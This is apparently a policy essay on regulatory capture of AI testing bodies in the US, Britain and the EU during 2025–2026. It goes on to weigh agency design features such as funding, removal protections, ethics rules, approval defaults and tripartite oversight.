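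Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation, pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, CIO Dive reported. He wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

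Those examples are among the dangers that worry the safety movement most, so the movement lost less than the new name suggested. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". People who worry about biased AI systems had more reason to feel left out.

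Testing also remained voluntary, as developers preferred, and it expanded. California Insider reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test new models before release. More developers had therefore agreed to federal testing under Trump, who promised less regulation, than under Biden, whose administration founded the institute.

The simplest explanation for the change of mission is that a new president kept a campaign promise. Technology investors who had supported his campaign may have influenced that promise, in which case they influenced the party and did not need to influence the agency.

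### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen someone else.

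That was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

Burns's removal is hard to describe as a victory for either camp. People worried about industry capture would object to a director who had worked for the two leading developers, but the White House seems to have objected only to Anthropic. One of Anthropic's rivals might have been pleased, but showing that it had captured the appointment would require evidence that it had asked for Burns to go.

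The administration treated Anthropic more strictly in other ways. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general release, the White House stopped it from giving more companies early access, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The government examined OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 less closely, although the model was almost as capable and OpenAI shared it with fewer restrictions. Later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models, citing the risk of cyberattacks.

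Security could justify each of these steps, but it does not explain why two similar models were treated so differently. Political hostility might explain the difference, but so might the fact that Mythos came first and officials were making up the procedure as they went. Not all officials were hostile. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen communication with the company.

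### Who changed the testing order?

The clearest evidence of industry influence comes from an executive order on testing, because the public knows roughly what the president planned to sign before people lobbied him and what he signed afterwards.

In May 2026 Trump was about to approve a system in which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony, when executives were already travelling to Washington. Kahn reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory.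 Musk denied influencing the decision and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign.

People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the callers' push succeeded because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), there were also practical doubts about whether a developer that shared a model with the government could let allied countries test it too.

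Safety advocates wanted more than the draft offered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threatened national security. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models.

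Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the postponement. The maximum early-access period had dropped from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The rest of the text may have changed very little, as *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that it was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

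So the plan changed after a lobbying campaign, in the direction the lobbyists wanted. That is better evidence than most accusations of capture have. But Trump's explanation was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, a worry he could have had without Sacks. It's also unclear whether the public lost anything. If the agencies can finish their tests in 30 days, a 90-day window would only have delayed the benefits of new models. If they need 60 days, they now have to stop halfway, and the change would look like corrosive capture.

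Companies were on both sides of this contest, so the outcome was not a win for the industry as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the original plan. Musk's company, xAI, had agreed to CAISI's tests that same month, so he probably did not object to all government testing. Google's Kent Walker called the signed order "an important step forward", according to ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. The final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), left the choice with developers. Its opening section credits American success partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

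### Why did CAISI stop publishing?

The order moved much of the work away from CAISI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director helps to set the threshold for early government access and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Commerce officials had wanted to keep the lead on testing, and the intelligence agencies had wanted to take it over, so rivalry between departments may be enough to explain the result, even if neither companies nor campaigners influenced it.

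A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the unofficial tracker The Standing, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

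In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company wants its inspector to keep quiet. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that CAISI might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. But American developers also stood to lose from the silence, since CAISI had publicly compared their models with weaker Chinese ones, and OpenAI was asking for a stronger centre.

It makes sense to keep secret how a model broke into a computer, but less sense to keep secret that it could. Whatever the reason for the silence, nobody outside the government could now tell if a developer had persuaded officials to soften a report.

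In October the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to work under Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

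Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, because its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. But a tester that reports to the president's staff will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president, whichever camp it would help.

### What did the White House accord change?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments about audits and controls on frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep these commitments.

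The accord fell short of the regulation that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and many safety advocates had called for. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm and that companies could choose their own pace. The accord is closest to what Huang described. But Trump had already rejected new rules several times that month, so he didn't need Huang to persuade him to accept a voluntary agreement.

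Amodei and Altman still gained from the accord, because they could say that they had accepted outside checks while keeping a large say in what those checks would be. OpenAI later cited the accord when it named four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord gave the two men what they wanted if they mainly wanted to look responsible, but not if they sincerely wanted binding rules, and we can't tell from the accord which they wanted.

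The accord may matter more in court than in Washington. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If a developer skipped an outside audit and its model then caused an accident, a victim could argue that the developer was careless, since its largest competitors had promised audits.

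On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the testing centre's current name uses his term. Neither developers nor safety advocates had an obvious reason to want this. The order also requires the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of the term by late November. If Congress adopted a narrow one, some systems could fall outside laws that now cover them.

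### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. The force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

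When Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to the official biography quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But Trump described Clayton's new job as coordination.

Advocates of a pause start at a disadvantage with him. In September he told CNBC that other countries would keep developing AI and that no American should think a pause was "a good strategy". Advocates with smaller demands may do better. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in late October requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models.

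It is too early to say whom the force serves. It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might misuse American AI. Neither developers nor safety advocates have much reason to object to this focus.

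Clayton's report will be more informative. If it recommends mandatory disclosure, the advocates will have won something Trump has resisted. If it recommends overriding state laws and leaves federal standards voluntary, Leading the Future's donors will be happier, though the president also prefers that outcome.

### Do White House officials have money at stake?

David Sacks has faced the most scrutiny. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments while advising Trump, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy despite some of his holdings. Sacks called the report a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for part-time government employees and public service had cost him money.

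The count may overstate the conflict, because almost any software company now has some tie to AI, and a list of investments doesn't show how much each is worth. But the waivers support the critics on one point, because an official needs a waiver only when his work could affect his own finances.

Sacks's phone call about the testing order fits both his financial interests and his opinions. An investor in AI companies might lose money if new models were delayed. He has also argued publicly that regulation harms innovation and helps China, and he may well believe it. To tell which motive mattered, a critic would have to find a case where his interests and opinions conflicted, such as a rule that would have protected his investments from competitors, and see what he did.

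Sacks no longer held the White House post when he made the call. He co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has asked for its own report on AI's risks. Axios described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person carrying on Sacks's approach inside the White House.

Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The firm's two founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Kupor's former job shows where he made his career and his friends, which could matter for cultural capture, but it doesn't show what he owns today. Clayton's former role as chair of the board of the investment company Apollo Global Management doesn't show his current holdings either. Senior federal officials have to disclose their holdings, so there is no need to infer them from past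 jobs.

### Britain's institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the British institute. Hogarth had connections to both developers and the AI safety movement. He had invested in Anthropic, and that spring he had published a Financial Times essay calling for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build advanced AI models.

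Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services. The government kept the tests that safety advocates cared about most, but ruled out work that might have helped people worried about discrimination.

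Britain made this change almost four months before Lutnick made a similar one in Washington, so Republican politics can't fully explain the turn from safety to security. The British government may have wanted to please Trump, attract investment or give a small staff a narrower job.

Labour had also promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Developers can still refuse to let the institute test their models, so on this question the outcome has favoured them over safety advocates. But the institute can't be blamed for that, because the government decides whether to propose a law.

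The British institute's dependence on developers' goodwill limited its access to models early on. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given it access to new models before release. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute has published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five large language models it had tested. It didn't name the models, so the report embarrassed the industry but didn't lose any one company customers. By 2026 it was publishing results about named models. Its tests of GPT-5.5 indicated that the model was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos, which was awkward for OpenAI because it was giving its partners easier access than Anthropic was.

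These reports are evidence against the idea that the institute simply protects the companies it depends on. It could still be holding back worse results, since it often keeps its findings private. Its tests also can't be compared with a universal standard. Andrew Strait, who recently left the institute, told the Associated Press that none exists for testing the safety of AI systems.

If developers gave the institute less time with their next model after a harsh public review, its staff would learn to be gentler. The dates of access for each model would show whether this happens, and publishing them would reveal nothing about how to misuse AI.

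### How Europe wrote its code

The EU's AI Act sets out the duties of developers of general-purpose models only in broad terms. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The AI Office ran the drafting and appointed independent experts to chair it. About a thousand people and organisations took part, and the chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text in July 2025.

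The chairs' backgrounds are mixed evidence of capture by the safety movement. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and probably the most famous researcher to warn of catastrophe from AI, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in the movement, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. But that group's chair was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament better known for criticising the power of technology companies, and other chairs specialised in copyright or transparency.

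The most revealing change between drafts concerned discrimination. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft, it was on a list of further risks that developers only had to consider. Civil society groups objected, and so did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final text requires developers to assess four specified risks in every case:

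- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

In Washington, critics such as Deborah Raji feared rules like these, which take extinction seriously and treat present harms as optional. But the movement may not have caused this. Developers also wanted a shorter list of risks, because they have to pay to assess each one. A code that concentrated on catastrophe could please both the movement and the developers, and the published drafts don't show whose comments were decisive.

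Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had a different complaint. It objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less opportunity to speak. The workshops did take place, and for a decent reason, since the code had to describe tests that only developers had run. But they also let companies argue without anyone there to answer them.

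Some companies were unhappy too. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach, while authors' and publishers' groups thought the same rules were too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code.

That pattern is hard to reconcile with capture by "the industry". It fits Stigler's idea somewhat better, because Meta had published the weights of its leading models and would find it harder to control those models after release. But Mistral also publishes weights, and it signed.

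### What can the AI Office's first months show?

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion. No American or British body in this field can impose a comparable fine.

Three months is too short a time to judge how the Office uses these powers. Before it fines a company, the Commission has to gather evidence and let the company answer, which would take even a strict regulator more than three months. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Little visible enforcement in the autumn could therefore mean leniency, careful preparation or good compliance, and a burst of document requests could mean very little if no further action followed.

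The Office's treatment of Meta would be worth watching, because Meta didn't sign the code and so can't use it to show that it complies. If the Office examined Meta more closely than the companies that signed, it would be using the code as intended, but if it accepted weaker evidence, Meta would have benefited from refusing to sign. It would also be worth watching whether the Office ever rejects a risk assessment from a company that signed, since a company can easily sign without doing careful work if nobody checks it.

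### Do these bodies follow the government of the day?

The American record fits this explanation better than capture by either camp. Biden's appointees set up a safety institute, and Trump's gave it a new mission, two new names and a narrower role. The White House removed a director over his link to Anthropic, stopped the centre from publishing and then brought it under closer control. Developers and advocates both asked for a stronger centre and didn't get one.

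The testing order is the main exception. Trump's officials had negotiated the 90-day version for weeks, so people outside the government appear to have changed what the government wanted. That the American body follows the president is therefore only part of the answer, because companies can call him directly. Their influence has moved to these calls, where there are no public comments, no drafts to compare and no way to appeal.

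A testing centre is not captured just because it obeys an elected government, and a president who campaigned against AI rules has some right to a centre that reflects his position. But voters don't seem to want what they are getting. If the Future of Life Institute's poll is roughly right, most Republicans wanted more testing than Trump's order requires. The institute chose the questions, so true support may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to reverse the result.

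Britain fits this pattern less well, since a change of party altered the institute's name and priorities but left most of its work intact. This is perhaps because Conservatives and Labour disagreed less about AI than Republicans and Democrats did. The EU doesn't allow such a comparison yet, as Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019. But the Commission's position on AI still changed, and in February 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Elections can't explain that, but pressure from companies, Washington or national governments worried about growth could.

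The United States may soon provide a better test. Democrats won control in Congress in November, while the president and the main lobbying groups stayed the same. If the new committees hold hearings and CAISI starts publishing again, politicians will have made the difference. If CAISI publishes nothing until a developer wants its results made public, that would point to the industry's influence.

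## Which features of a public agency make it harder to capture?

The new Congress could create a regulator for frontier AI, and its members would then have to decide whose influence worried them most. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger points out in *Designing Agency Independence* (2011) that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from. A rule that limits developers' influence may give more influence to advocates or to the president.

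Lawyers have traditionally focused on independence from the president. Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) argues that this approach largely ignores why legislators create independent agencies, which is often that they fear capture. She identifies five neglected features that protect an agency when one side is much better organised than the other. AI politics may be more evenly matched than the cases she had in mind, since the two camps spent almost the same amount on the 2026 midterms. A designer therefore has to consider how each feature would affect pressure from both camps, since it may weaken one and strengthen the other.

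### Should a regulator also promote the industry?

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. An official who found a serious flaw in a reactor design created a problem for colleagues who were trying to get reactors built. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

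It is hard to tell how much the split achieved. The NRC inherited the old commission's safety staff, and in 1987 a House subcommittee accused it of being too cosy with the industry. Other critics blame the NRC for making reactors too slow and expensive to build. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected. In 2024 Congress partly reversed course, telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

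Giving a regulator responsibility only for safety reduces developers' influence over it, because officials no longer have to worry about the industry's sales. It also increases safety advocates' influence, because the public blames the regulator for accidents but rarely notices when a useful product arrives late. A legislature can correct for this by telling the regulator to count what users lose from delay, which is different from telling it to help American developers beat foreign ones. The American testing centre has a small version of the old commission's problem, since it tests models and also serves as the industry's main contact in government.

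Governments can have their own conflict of interest. The Minerals Management Service oversaw the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it, so the government got its money sooner if wells opened sooner. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the agency's staff accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies they regulated. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones. An AI regulator could face a similar conflict if its government owned shares in a developer.

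### Who pays for the regulator?

Elected officials can weaken a tax-funded regulator by cutting its budget. Developers can lobby for the cut, which is easier than getting a popular law repealed. A poorly funded regulator also has more reason to accept staff paid by a nonprofit, which helps advocates. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for work on AI, partly to reduce companies' influence.

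An agency can instead charge the companies it regulates. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and by the early 2020s fees from industry supplied almost half of its budget. In return, the FDA accepted target dates for finishing its reviews. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the targets with the industry.

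Reviews became much faster, which helped patients as well as companies. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a target date were more likely than drugs it approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. Even if Carpenter is right, his finding is about deadlines, which Congress could have imposed without fees.

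The example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggests that industry fees alone do not make a regulator lenient. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, yet people complain more about its slowness than its haste. One reason may be that it charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, so a long review does not cost it money.

An agency funded by fees from the companies it regulates is easier to capture when those companies can switch to another regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal banking regulators by changing its legal status. Its new regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide was in serious trouble within a year, and in 2010 Congress passed a law to abolish the Office.

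An AI regulator funded by industry fees would depend on a few companies. Suppose the largest of five developers pays $40 million of an office's $100 million annual budget. If that developer could escape the fee by moving to another state, the office's director would know when she read the company's test results that the office could lose two-fifths of its budget. A fee on sales to customers in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters, would remove most of the threat. The legislature should also set the rate, so that the office never has to negotiate its income with the companies it tests.

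### Who can dismiss the person in charge?

Until recently, Congress could try to protect a regulator from the president by putting a commission in charge and letting him dismiss its members only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

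The decision concerned only that commission, and on the same day the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection. But similar provisions for dozens of other commissions are now in doubt. The Court treated writing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court as executive power, which the president must control. An AI regulator that could license models or fine developers would almost certainly exercise that power. A body that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to protection, although the Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends.

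State governments have more freedom, because the decision rests on the part of the federal Constitution that deals with the president. New York's legislature could give the head of DIGIT a fixed term if the state constitution allows it.

A fixed term protects a director who publishes an embarrassing test result, but it also protects one who has grown too close to a developer. The side whose allies make the first appointments benefits most. When the president can dismiss the director at any time, developers and advocates have good reason to lobby the White House instead, as several technology executives and investors reportedly did over the 2026 testing order.

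Congress still has weaker ways to limit the president's control of a commission. It can require the Senate to confirm members, require a minimum number of members to be present before the commission acts (a quorum), or require more than a simple majority of votes. None of these is a complete defence, since a president who wanted the commission to do nothing could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

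A voting rule can also help a lobby. On a five-member commission where the president's party holds three seats, requiring four votes would force the majority to persuade at least one member of the other party. But a lobby that wanted to block a decision would need only two members instead of three. This would help developers if they may release a model unless the commission objects, and advocates of delay if developers must wait for its approval.

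### Which recruits do strict ethics rules deter?

Most staffing rules are meant to make a future job in industry less tempting. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the banking regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service. The FDA and the NRC restrict their employees from owning shares in companies they regulate. A bank examiner who has led the supervision of a large bank must wait out a one-year cooling-off period before working for it.

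Higher pay helps a regulator attract good candidates but does less to remove temptation. If the regulator raised the hypothetical tester's salary from $150,000 to $250,000, the expected pay she stood to gain by going easy on a developer would fall from $22,500 to $17,500 a year, a drop of only about a fifth.

Rules about shares and later jobs also change who applies, which can favour the safety movement unintentionally. Suppose 20 people are qualified to test frontier models, of whom 14 work at developers and six at safety nonprofits. A ban on holding developers' shares deters none of the nonprofit staff but half of the developers' staff, because much of their wealth is in shares they cannot easily sell while the company is private. The proportion of candidates from the safety movement then rises from 30% to 46%.

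The regulator could reduce this effect by giving recruits time to sell their shares and keeping them away from decisions about their old employer until they have. Federal tax law already lets officials who must sell shares postpone the tax on their gains. Applying the cooling-off period to jobs at advocacy groups would also make sense. Otherwise a tester could write an alarming report and the next month join a nonprofit that campaigns on it.

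If the White House can waive the ethics rules for its favourites, the rules won't bind the people the president most wants to hire. Publishing each waiver with the reasons for it would at least let critics see who got one.

There is little evidence that these rules prevent capture. Third Bit attributes the relative independence of food safety regulators in Sweden, South Korea and Singapore partly to officials not building their careers mainly in the industry, but cites no study to support this. Studies of the revolving door have reached different conclusions about how often officials go easy on future employers. The loss of recruits is easier to predict, especially in a field where so few people have the skills.

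### Who gains from vague rules?

A legislature can write a fixed rule, such as a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, or a broad standard, such as a duty to avoid unreasonable risks. A broad standard lets officials deal with dangers nobody foresaw, but it also gives lobbyists more to argue about.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, think regulators face a dilemma here, because the conditions that encourage useful cooperation with companies also encourage capture and corruption. They cite a 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite wrote with Peter Grabosky. Regulators were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, in four circumstances:

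- they oversaw few companies
- they oversaw a single industry
- the same inspectors dealt regularly with the same companies
- many inspectors had worked in the industry

A specialised AI regulator would probably meet all four conditions. The usual remedies for capture are to limit officials' discretion, rotate them among the companies they oversee and make one agency responsible for several industries. *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite's original article, acknowledges in its summary that these remedies also make cooperation harder. Rotation would be especially difficult in an office with only a few experts on frontier models. New York has already adopted part of the last remedy, perhaps for other reasons, by placing DIGIT inside a department that mainly oversees banks and insurers.

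Fixed rules leave less room for lobbying after they are adopted, but they make it more valuable to influence the text beforehand. In an interview with Wei and colleagues, one expert described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening the exemption for open-source software and raising the amount of computing power that would make a model count as advanced. If companies win such a change, they avoid the affected duties for as long as the text stays in force.

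Advocates can also secure a bad fixed rule. In the late 1970s, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur eastern coal both supported rules that in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the stations burned cleaner western coal. Eastern producers kept their customers, and the public paid more than necessary for cleaner air. An AI law that required one safety technique could protect the developers that already used it.

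Developers sometimes prefer precise rules to vague ones. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought companies wanted "regulatory certainty, that regulations don't just fluctuate every second". A developer about to spend a billion dollars training a model wants to know whether it will be able to sell the model. Elected officials often gain more from vagueness, because a new administration can reinterpret a phrase like "unreasonable risk" without asking the legislature to change it. Advocates may benefit from vague rules under a sympathetic administration and lose those gains after the next election.

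Ayres and Braithwaite would let officials keep wide discretion and back it with severe penalties. Officials would first try to persuade a company, then threaten fines, and withdraw its licence only if everything else failed. Ayres and Braithwaite expect a regulator with these powers to need them less often, because companies know how far it can go. New York caps its fines at $3 million, which a leading developer could pay without changing its plans.

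### What happens if the regulator does nothing?

The law can let developers release a model unless the regulator blocks it, or forbid release until the regulator approves. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments consider requiring approval for frontier models, as they do for drugs, though it lists several steps they should take first.

Suppose 15 new models arrive in a year and the regulator has time to review ten. If developers may release models without approval, five reach the public unexamined, and developers gain when the legislature cuts the regulator's budget. If developers need approval, five models wait, and developers want the regulator to have a bigger budget so that reviews go faster. The desire for faster reviews helps explain why drug companies were willing to pay the FDA.

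The FDA works under both defaults. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but it can generally sell a dietary supplement unless the FDA acts. The agency proposed restrictions on ephedra, a stimulant in diet pills, in 1997 and did not ban supplements containing it until 2004, after reports of heart attacks and strokes. Companies could keep selling the supplements during those seven years, whereas a new drug would have stayed off the market.

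Under a 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical if the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not act within 90 days. Since 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk before production starts. Manufacturers have complained about delays ever since. When the EPA is slow, the harm now falls on the companies and their customers instead of on people exposed to the chemicals.

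Requiring approval strengthens safety advocates, since any doubt or shortage of staff delays a decision. It also strengthens elected officials, because a president who disliked one developer could tell the regulator to delay that developer's application. The White House's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 makes that worry realistic. Large developers might accept the system if smaller ones struggled to pay for it.

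A time limit could reduce these dangers. The law might let a developer release its model after 60 days unless the regulator published reasons for a longer delay. A hostile official would then have to defend the delay in public. But the FDA's experience suggests that officials might rush as the deadline approached, so the law should let them extend it easily when tests are unfinished.

### Can outside groups watch the regulator?

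Ayres and Braithwaite propose to counter capture by adding a public interest group as a third party to regulation, which they call tripartism. The group would have all the information the regulator has, a seat at the regulator's negotiations with a company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

Their argument starts with political scientist John Scholz's game about pollution control. A company can be open about its problems or evade the rules, and a regulator can be flexible or insist on every technicality. In Scholz's figures, the company removes 100 tons of sulphur a year for $2 million if it is open and the regulator is flexible. If the company evades the rules and the regulator insists on every technicality, the company removes only 75 tons and pays $3 million.

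The same game applies to an AI developer. The points below are invented, and the regulator's points stand for benefits to the public, excluding the developer.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is open | Developer 8, regulator 8 | Developer 0, regulator 10 |
| Developer evades | Developer 10, regulator 0 | Developer 4, regulator 4 |

If the regulator and the developer meet only once, each does better by taking advantage of the other, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 points. If they expect to keep meeting, the regulator can do better by being flexible until the developer evades, then strict until the developer is open again. A developer that evades once gains 2 points in that round, but to restore trust it must then be open while the regulator is still strict, and so loses 8 points.

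Capture changes what the regulator wants. Suppose it gives weight *w* to the developer's points and 1 − *w* to its own. When the developer is open, strictness is worth 10(1 − *w*) to the regulator and flexibility is worth 8, so it prefers flexibility once *w* exceeds 0.2. When the developer evades, strictness is worth 4 and flexibility is worth 10*w*, so it stops punishing evasion once *w* exceeds 0.4.

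A regulator with a weight of 0.3 therefore treats an honest developer reasonably and still punishes one that cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" because it leaves society better off, though most people would call it fair regulation. If the weight is above 0.4, the developer can evade the rules and keep its 10 points while the public gets nothing. The aim is to keep the regulator's sympathy from rising above that level.

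When an outside group is involved, it may still sue a developer that has won over the regulator. Suppose evading the rules is worth $25 million to the developer and winning over the regulator costs $10 million, so the developer gains by doing it. If it also has to win over two outside groups at $10 million each, the total cost is $30 million, more than evasion is worth. Some campaigners may refuse any amount, and Ayres and Braithwaite give the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example.

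### What if the group is captured or goes too far?

A developer could also try to capture the group. Adding another group to watch the first would only postpone the problem, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rivals to be able to replace the first group. They borrow the idea from economists who argue that even a monopolist may keep prices low if a competitor could easily enter its market. A group that made a corrupt deal could lose its seat to a rival, and its leaders could lose their jobs to critics among their own members. This works only if members and rivals can find out about the group's deals.

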